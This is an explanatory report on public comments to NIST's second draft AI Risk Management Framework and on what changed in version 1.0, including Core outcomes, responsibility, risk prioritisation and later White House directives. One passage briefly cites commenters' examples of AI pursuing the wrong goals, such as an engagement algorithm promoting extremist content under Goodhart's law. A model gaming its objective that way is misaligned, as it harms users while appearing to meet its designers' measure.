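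Industry was divided on assessing unintended uses and impacts. ITI, much like UC Berkeley, wanted Map to cover foreseeable unintended uses. The Chamber warned that assessing unintended impacts could consume a lot of resources "with no concrete outcome", and asked for guidance on how to do it. UC Berkeley had partly addressed that concern by asking only for reasonably foreseeable uses to be covered, though after something goes wrong, people can disagree about whether it was foreseeable.

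Two of UC Berkeley's requests were for small changes in wording. MEASURE 2.5 called for demonstrating that the "deployed product" was safe, which could suggest that safety testing can wait until after release. UC Berkeley preferred "the product to be deployed". It also wanted NIST to change "use" to "uses", because models such as GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, have many applications. An organisation that considers only one intended use could miss harms and benefits from the others.

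Others asked for more on how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals. The Federation of American Scientists suggested renaming the safety section "Safety & Value Alignment". Eth wanted the appendix on AI's distinctive risks to cover Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. UC Berkeley gave the example of a social media algorithm that learns to raise engagement by recommending extremist content. Such an algorithm improves the measure its designers chose without achieving what they presumably wanted. DeepMind's *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft* asked NIST to encourage deliberation about complex longer-term risks from advancing capabilities.

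### Who is responsible for a general-purpose model

BSA complained that NIST seemed to assume a single organisation fully controls the whole lifecycle. When one company builds a model and another puts it to use, each can see only part of the risk, because the buyer may never see the training data and the vendor may not know what its customers do with the model. BSA wanted NIST to explain that responsibility depends on the kind of model and on how far the customer has customised or retrained it. It also proposed adding that deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, "are responsible for contextual decisions" about how to use it. ITI likewise wanted NIST to make clear that developers have less control than deployers.

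The Federation of American Scientists feared that users would bear the whole burden. It wanted developers to explain in plain language when a system is likely to work and when it will fail.

These positions are compatible if each party gets the information it needs to meet its responsibilities. An employer can decide whether to use a language model to screen applicants, but it needs the developer to disclose problems such as the model's poor handling of foreign qualifications. BSA's proposed sentence, on its own, would make the employer responsible without giving it any right to that information.

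DeepMind asked for a profile on general-purpose systems, partly because the European Union was considering rules for them. But it said that so many organisations build and use such a system that it is unclear whose perspective the profile should take. It also doubted that a use case profile could allocate responsibility among them.

### Burden, standards and enforcement

The industry groups' other requests were mostly about making the framework easier to adopt.

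| Request | Who asked | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fifth function, Respond, for incidents | ITI | Including incident response in Manage plays down the need for a separate plan |
| Align with international standards, or map the framework to them | ITI | Different terms cause duplicate work and conflicting interpretations |
| Let organisations choose which systems the framework covers | ITI | Covering every AI system would be burdensome |
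| Explain how to phase the framework in | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Smaller companies have fewer resources |
| Replace "auditing" with "assessment" in the Playbook | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Auditing lacks robust technical standards |
| Expand the guidance on impact assessments | BSA | They help organisations identify risks and ways to reduce them |

Two of ITI's requests conflict. ITI wanted a separate Respond function, an idea it took from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which has separate functions for responding to an incident and recovering from one. It also wanted NIST to follow ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management above any other standard. That standard was due out in January 2023, the same month as AI RMF 1.0. By ITI's own account, it treats response as part of risk treatment, which corresponds to Manage, so a separate Respond function would make the two documents less alike.

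Because the framework is voluntary, companies can already leave out any system they like. A formal outcome letting them choose could be useful if it made them record what they had excluded and why. But it could also let an employer apply the framework to its weather forecasts, leave out its hiring tool and advertise that it follows NIST's guidance.

EPIC argued that companies could ignore the guidance or falsely claim to follow it, and asked NIST to build in enforcement actions and penalties. NIST could not do this because Congress had asked it for a voluntary framework. EPIC's more realistic fallback was guidance that regulators and lawmakers could use to write their own rules. The Innocence Project accepted that NIST is not a regulator and suggested that it certify or publicly recognise organisations with a robust record of using the framework. DeepMind supported voluntary standards but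 thought they could later develop into regulation if needed.

The Chamber wanted a gradual path for small companies. EPIC wanted NIST to put more specific examples in the framework itself, because without them a small company may have to pay consultants to tell it what compliance looks like. NIST could do both, for instance by showing what a ten-person company might do in its first year. DeepMind also wanted examples of adequate implementation, but warned that too much detail in the Playbook could turn risk management into box-ticking.

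Impact assessments, at least, had support on both sides. EPIC praised NIST for recommending them, and Microsoft welcomed the attention to them as well.

### Whether the words fit

Avanade, a technology consultancy, annotated NIST's draft. It argued that "accountable" does not describe an AI system, because nobody can usefully praise, blame or penalise one, and that a person or organisation is accountable for the system. It objected to "bias is managed" for a similar reason, since someone other than the system has to manage the bias. It thought "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan and suggested saying that a system protects privacy.

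The point about accountability matters in practice because an employer's records could describe its hiring tool as accountable without naming the manager who answers for a wrongful rejection. Some of Avanade's other comments are less convincing. It argued that AI's heavy environmental impact is not a risk because it is already known, but NIST defined risk by probability and consequences, so a certain harm still counts as a risk, with a probability of 100%.

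CSET wanted NIST to separate the paired characteristics, such as "secure and resilient". It argued that pairing two qualities implies a special relationship between them and draws attention away from other conflicts. Avanade argued that a system can be transparent but only people can be accountable, which is another reason to separate transparency from accountability. CSET also asked NIST to add environmental impact to the Core, apparently overlooking that MEASURE 2.10 already covered it.

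DeepMind approved of the new list of seven characteristics but thought NIST made trustworthiness sound like something a system either has or lacks. It preferred to describe trustworthiness as a spectrum that depends on the context. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists did not want organisations to reduce accuracy to one number. It asked for a minimum level of accuracy for the group a system serves worst. In the hiring example, an employer that reported only the tool's 88% agreement with recruiters could miss a gap between 94% agreement for men (564 of 600) and 79% for women (316 of 400).

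### The October workshop

NIST invited further feedback on the framework and the Playbook at its third workshop, held on 18 and 19 October, less than three weeks after the comment deadline. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* (2022) says the think tank planned to attend and raise its remaining concerns.

The agenda had sessions on profiles, on other approaches to risk and on each of the four functions. Profiles were an obvious topic because, in written comments, ITI and the Chamber had asked for profiles on hiring and lending, and DeepMind had asked for one on general-purpose systems. The ACLU had asked for examples of failure. The agenda lists only what NIST planned to discuss, so it doesn't show which of these requests participants repeated or what else they asked for.

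## What changed between the second draft and version 1.0?

Between August 2022 and January 2023, NIST added 12 outcomes to the Core, for a total of 72, and kept the four functions and 19 categories. Most of the new outcomes concern systems already in use and the people who run them. NIST also made some short edits with larger effects, such as removing "human-defined" from its definition of an AI system. Many of the other differences only rearrange material.

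### What only moved

Near the front, NIST's August draft listed ten attributes the framework should have, such as plain language and ease of use. Version 1.0 moved the list to Appendix D, where Tabassi writes that the attributes "have remained intact" since work began. That is not quite right, because the March draft's list did not include "pro-innovation", which NIST added in August. NIST kept the word in version 1.0, although the ACLU had warned that readers could take it to mean that high-tech solutions are better than simple ones.

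A boxed passage on human factors became Appendix C and grew to about two pages. Both versions discuss who should oversee an AI system and how people's own biases affect its use. The appendix adds that in some tasks, such as judging images, a person and an AI system together can make more biased decisions than either would alone, though a well-organised team can also do better. NIST also added three outcomes on human oversight and operators' skills to the Core.

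The main text of version 1.0 no longer includes the table that matched NIST's terms to those of the OECD, the proposed EU AI Act and a US executive order. NIST's framework page now lists a separate "crosswalk" among the companion documents. Fairness moved from third to last in the list of trustworthiness characteristics, but NIST did not say the order was a ranking.

### Short edits to the definitions

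The August draft defined an AI system as one that pursued "human-defined objectives". The final definition says only "objectives", although NIST credited the same two sources for both. Suppose one program sets weekly sales targets for another, which adjusts prices to meet them. The August wording would have let a company argue that the second program was not an AI system because no person defined its objectives, but the final wording does not.

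Version 1.0 changed "bias is managed" to "harmful bias managed". The new label fits the text better, because NIST had already said that bias is not always negative. A tool for hiring lorry drivers that favours people with a lorry licence is biased in a statistical sense, but that bias does not need correcting. However, an organisation now has to decide which biases are harmful, and it may judge its own system leniently.

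Version 1.0 dropped "physical or psychological harm" from the definition of safety. It defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. "Health" may well include mental health, but a company whose chatbot distresses people could more easily argue that the distress is not a safety problem. NIST presented both definitions as quotations from the same international standard, so it may have been correcting a misquotation.

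NIST also made validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and drew them as the base for the other characteristics. A hiring tool that ranks applicants at random could be private, secure and open about its method but still be useless. NIST put accountability and transparency in a vertical box beside the rest, because they relate to all of them. Version 1.0 describes trustworthiness as a spectrum, as DeepMind had asked, and states that it is only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

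In version 1.0, NIST replaced "shared responsibility of all AI actors" with "the role of AI actors", so accountability now depends more on what each actor did. NIST also added that organisations should consider the resources transparency requires and the need to protect proprietary information, as industry groups had wanted. It suggested that developers and deployers adjust their transparency and accountability practices when life or liberty is at stake.

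Version 1.0 omits the August draft's statement that the framework "is not a compliance mechanism". The omission does not create a duty to comply, because the framework is still voluntary and Appendix D still describes it as neutral between legal systems. But anyone who objects to the framework's use as a compliance test can no longer cite that statement from version 1.0.

### What NIST admitted it could not measure

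Version 1.0 adds two obstacles to the second draft's list of problems in measuring risk.

The first is the shortage of reliable metrics. Tabassi notes there is no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses. Organisations can also oversimplify a metric, game it, or rely on it in unexpected ways. This resembles the commenter Eth's point about Goodhart's law, though NIST did not use the name.

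The second is the lack of a good human baseline. NIST agreed with ITI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a system meant to assist or replace people needs a baseline, but warned that the comparison is hard to standardise. For example, a recruiter may interview applicants while a hiring tool reads only their CVs. Their error rates then describe different tasks, so a lower rate for the tool does not show that it does the recruiter's job better.

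NIST also wrote that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. ITI had mainly wanted NIST to say that such a risk isn't necessarily high. Saying that it isn't necessarily low is just as important, because it stops a company from treating missing evidence as a sign of low risk.

Finally, the August draft explained how NIST would number future versions, and version 1.0 adds that a review with formal input from the AI community "is expected" no later than 2028, though this is not a firm deadline.

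### Where the Core grew

| Function | Second draft | Version 1.0 | New outcomes, with their codes in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 15 | 19 | Match the level of risk management to risk tolerance (1.3); keep an inventory of AI systems (1.6); retire systems safely (1.7); define roles in human oversight (3.2) |
| Map | 18 | 18 | Assess operators' proficiency (3.4); define processes for human oversight (3.5) |
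| Measure | 18 | 22 | Monitor systems in production (2.4); examine transparency and accountability risks (2.8); check whether the tests work (2.13); let people report problems and appeal (3.3) |
| Manage | 9 | 13 | Document residual risks (1.4); respond to previously unknown risks (2.3); monitor pre-trained models (3.2); tell people about incidents (4.3) |
| Total | 60 | 72 | |

The table lists fourteen new outcomes, but the total rose by only twelve because Map lost two. NIST merged the outcome on identifying impacts with the one on estimating their likelihood, and it deleted MAP 5.3, on assessing benefits "versus impacts". MAP 5.3 was the closest thing left to the March draft's requirement that benefits outweigh risks. In the explanatory text, NIST still tells organisations to consider relative risks and benefits before they deploy a system, but no subcategory now covers weighing one against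 the other.

Risk tolerance has a much larger role in version 1.0, where five subcategories mention it, than in the August draft, where only MAP 1.5 did. An organisation's tolerance now affects how much risk management it does and how far it consults affected communities. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation must also show that a system's remaining safety risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". This gives the Core a limit on risk, although each organisation still chooses what that limit is.

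In version 1.0, the evaluation outcomes under MEASURE 2 cover all seven trustworthiness characteristics. NIST added the missing outcome on transparency and accountability. It also widened the outcome on "computational bias" to "fairness and bias", a broader category that can include recruiters' excessive trust in a hiring tool.

But NIST loosened some of the same outcomes. It dropped "regularly" from those on bias, privacy and security, and added the phrase "as identified in the MAP function" to eight of the thirteen outcomes in MEASURE 2. If the employer never identified a privacy risk when it mapped the tool, it could argue that it has no privacy risk to examine. The outcomes on tracking risks over time also cover unanticipated risks, so they should catch some of these omissions.

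MEASURE 2.4, the new outcome on monitoring systems in production, is useful but narrower than what the ACLU requested. It asks organisations to monitor the system's "functionality and behavior". The ACLU wanted them to monitor the setting as well, and gave the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when commuting and shopping patterns changed abruptly. A stock-ordering system trained on older data might keep working as designed while ordering the wrong goods, and a team following MEASURE 2.4 might notice the problem only after the orders go wrong.

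Some codes also changed meaning. MEASURE 2.5 covered safety in the August draft but covers validity and reliability in version 1.0. Safety moved to 2.6, which had been the code for bias, and bias moved to 2.11.

### Which risks need a response?

The wording on which risks to measure and respond to changed in both rounds of drafting. UC Berkeley objected to the August version, arguing that reducing several smaller risks can be worthwhile, and asked NIST to use "identified risks" for both measurement and responses. NIST largely met this request for measurement but not for responses.

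| Version | What to measure (MEASURE 1.1) | What to respond to (MANAGE 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial draft, March 2022 | "the enumerated risks" | "enumerated risks" |
| Second draft, August 2022 | "the most significant risks", with a record of any the organisation will not measure | "the most significant risks" |
| AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 | Risks "enumerated during the MAP function", starting with the most significant, with a record of any the organisation will not or cannot measure | Risks "deemed high priority" |

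The earlier bank example shows the difference. Fault A in the bank's loan system causes $10,000 of expected harm a year, and fault B causes $20,000. Suppose the bank also finds eight small faults, each causing $3,000 of expected harm a year and costing $500 to fix.

- Expected harm from the eight small faults: 8 × $3,000 = $24,000 a year
- Cost of fixing them: 8 × $500 = $4,000

The small faults together are worse than B, and they are cheap to repair. Under the March wording, the bank would choose ways to measure all ten faults and plan a response to each, though the response could be to accept the risk. Under the August wording, it could decide that only B was significant, note that it would not measure the other nine, and plan no response to them. Under version 1.0, it should measure B first and then work through the rest, or record which ones it will leave out. But if it gives high priority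 only to B, it still needs to plan a response only to B.

If loan officers operate the system, MANAGE 1.4, the new outcome on residual risk, does not cover the other nine faults. It is limited to documenting residual risks to "downstream acquirers" and "end users". The loan officers are the end users, and the applicants who bear the harm are "affected individuals" in NIST's terms. Elsewhere in version 1.0, NIST acknowledges that residual risk affects such people too, so their absence from MANAGE 1.4 may be an oversight. Either way, UC Berkeley's objection still applies to responses.

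### Which requests made it into the final text?

| Request | Who asked | Result | What version 1.0 contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that safety testing comes before release | UC Berkeley | Adopted | MEASURE 2.6 refers to the system "to be deployed" |
| Let an organisation's own staff count as outside reviewers | BSA | Adopted | GOVERN 5.1 covers people "external to the team" that built or deployed the system |
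| Say that deployers are responsible for contextual decisions | BSA | Adopted | Appendix A says so in nearly the same words |
| Give people ways to challenge decisions | ACLU | Partly adopted | MEASURE 3.3 covers appeals, but NIST included no right to opt out or correct false information |
| Treat switching a system off as routine | ACLU | Partly adopted | GOVERN 1.7 covers retirement, but organisations need not publish their conditions for abandoning a project |
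| Consider alternatives without AI, and keep a record | ACLU | Partly adopted | MANAGE 2.1 mentions "non-AI alternative systems" but requires no record |
| Make affected people decision-makers | ACLU | Partly adopted | Appendix A lists members of affected communities among those who design systems, but gives them no power to decide |
| Identify misuse under Map | UC Berkeley | Partly adopted | The explanatory text mentions uses beyond the intended ones, but no Map outcome requires a list of misuse cases |
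| Replace the "status quo" as a baseline with constitutional requirements | Innocence Project | Partly adopted | The baseline is now "appropriate benchmarks" |
| Create a profile for general-purpose systems | DeepMind | Partly adopted | NIST added a type of profile that can cover large language models, but no finished profile |
| Count data labellers as AI actors | ACLU | Not adopted | Appendix A does not name them |
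| Add a fifth function for responding to incidents | ITI | Not adopted | NIST added outcomes on incidents to Manage instead |
| Denounce emotion recognition | EPIC | Not adopted | The text does not mention it |

Under GOVERN 5.1 in version 1.0, an employer can now consult its own payroll department instead of applicants. NIST also wrote that engagement with affected communities may vary with a system's level of risk, another change BSA had wanted.

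The change to safety testing is smaller than it looks, because NIST had already told organisations to test systems before deployment in the August draft's introduction to Measure. NIST made the same change to the outcome on validity and reliability.

The suggestion closest in wording to the final text concerns emergent risks. In the August draft, organisations "will want to identify and track" them. UC Berkeley suggested saying instead that risk management efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and version 1.0 contains that phrase. NIST also added "abuse or misuse" to its passage on security, almost as the Berkeley group had proposed. Several of Avanade's small corrections also match the final text, including one about the availability of a system as well as its data.

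Matching wording does not prove that a comment caused a change. Besides written comments, Tabassi credits three workshops, public forums and many small meetings, where someone may have made the same suggestion. The Berkeley sentence is fairly strong evidence because its phrasing is distinctive, though NIST also used its opening words in the section on fairness, where the Berkeley group had not suggested them.

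Other changes are harder to trace to a particular comment. The ACLU and ITI both asked for more on retiring systems, so GOVERN 1.7 can't be attributed to either one alone. NIST may have taken the idea of alternatives without AI from its own draft Playbook, where, as the ACLU pointed out, it had already told designers to consider them first. The ACLU also complained that the policies in NIST's comparison table were all Western. NIST removed the table, but probably not for that reason, since it kept definitions from the OECD and international standards bodies.

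### What became of the carried-over text?

Some of the wording that NIST carried over from the second draft may be removed. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to drop references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from version 1.0, which affects some outcomes that came from the drafts.

The clearest target is GOVERN 3, the category that gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". NIST kept its wording from August. The category contains GOVERN 3.1, on diverse teams, and a related outcome, MAP 1.2, calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. GOVERN 3 also contains the new outcome on human oversight, GOVERN 3.2, which has little to do with diversity. If NIST deletes the whole category, GOVERN 3.2 will be deleted too unless NIST moves it elsewhere.

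The instruction's effect on the environmental impact outcome is less certain. This outcome was MEASURE 2.10 in the second draft and became MEASURE 2.12 in version 1.0, with almost the same wording. It refers to environmental impact and sustainability, but neither "climate change" nor "misinformation" appears in the running text of either version. NIST could therefore read the instruction literally and leave MEASURE 2.12 alone, or read it broadly and remove the outcome.

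Fairness may require the most judgement. NIST defines it as including "concerns for equality and equity", so removing every use of "equity" would change the definition of a trustworthiness characteristic. The outcome on testing for bias could stay, because it does not use the word.

NIST appears not to have issued a revised framework by early December 2026. In August 2026, a notice above NIST's online *Executive Summary* (2023), a copy of the framework's opening pages, still described a revision as "in progress". Under NIST's numbering system, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one would change the first number, such as to 2.0.

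The title could change too. The White House ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" in September 2026, and NIST's announcement of a draft report on attacks against machine learning has since used "SI systems" throughout (NIST, 2026). Some agencies still use "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).
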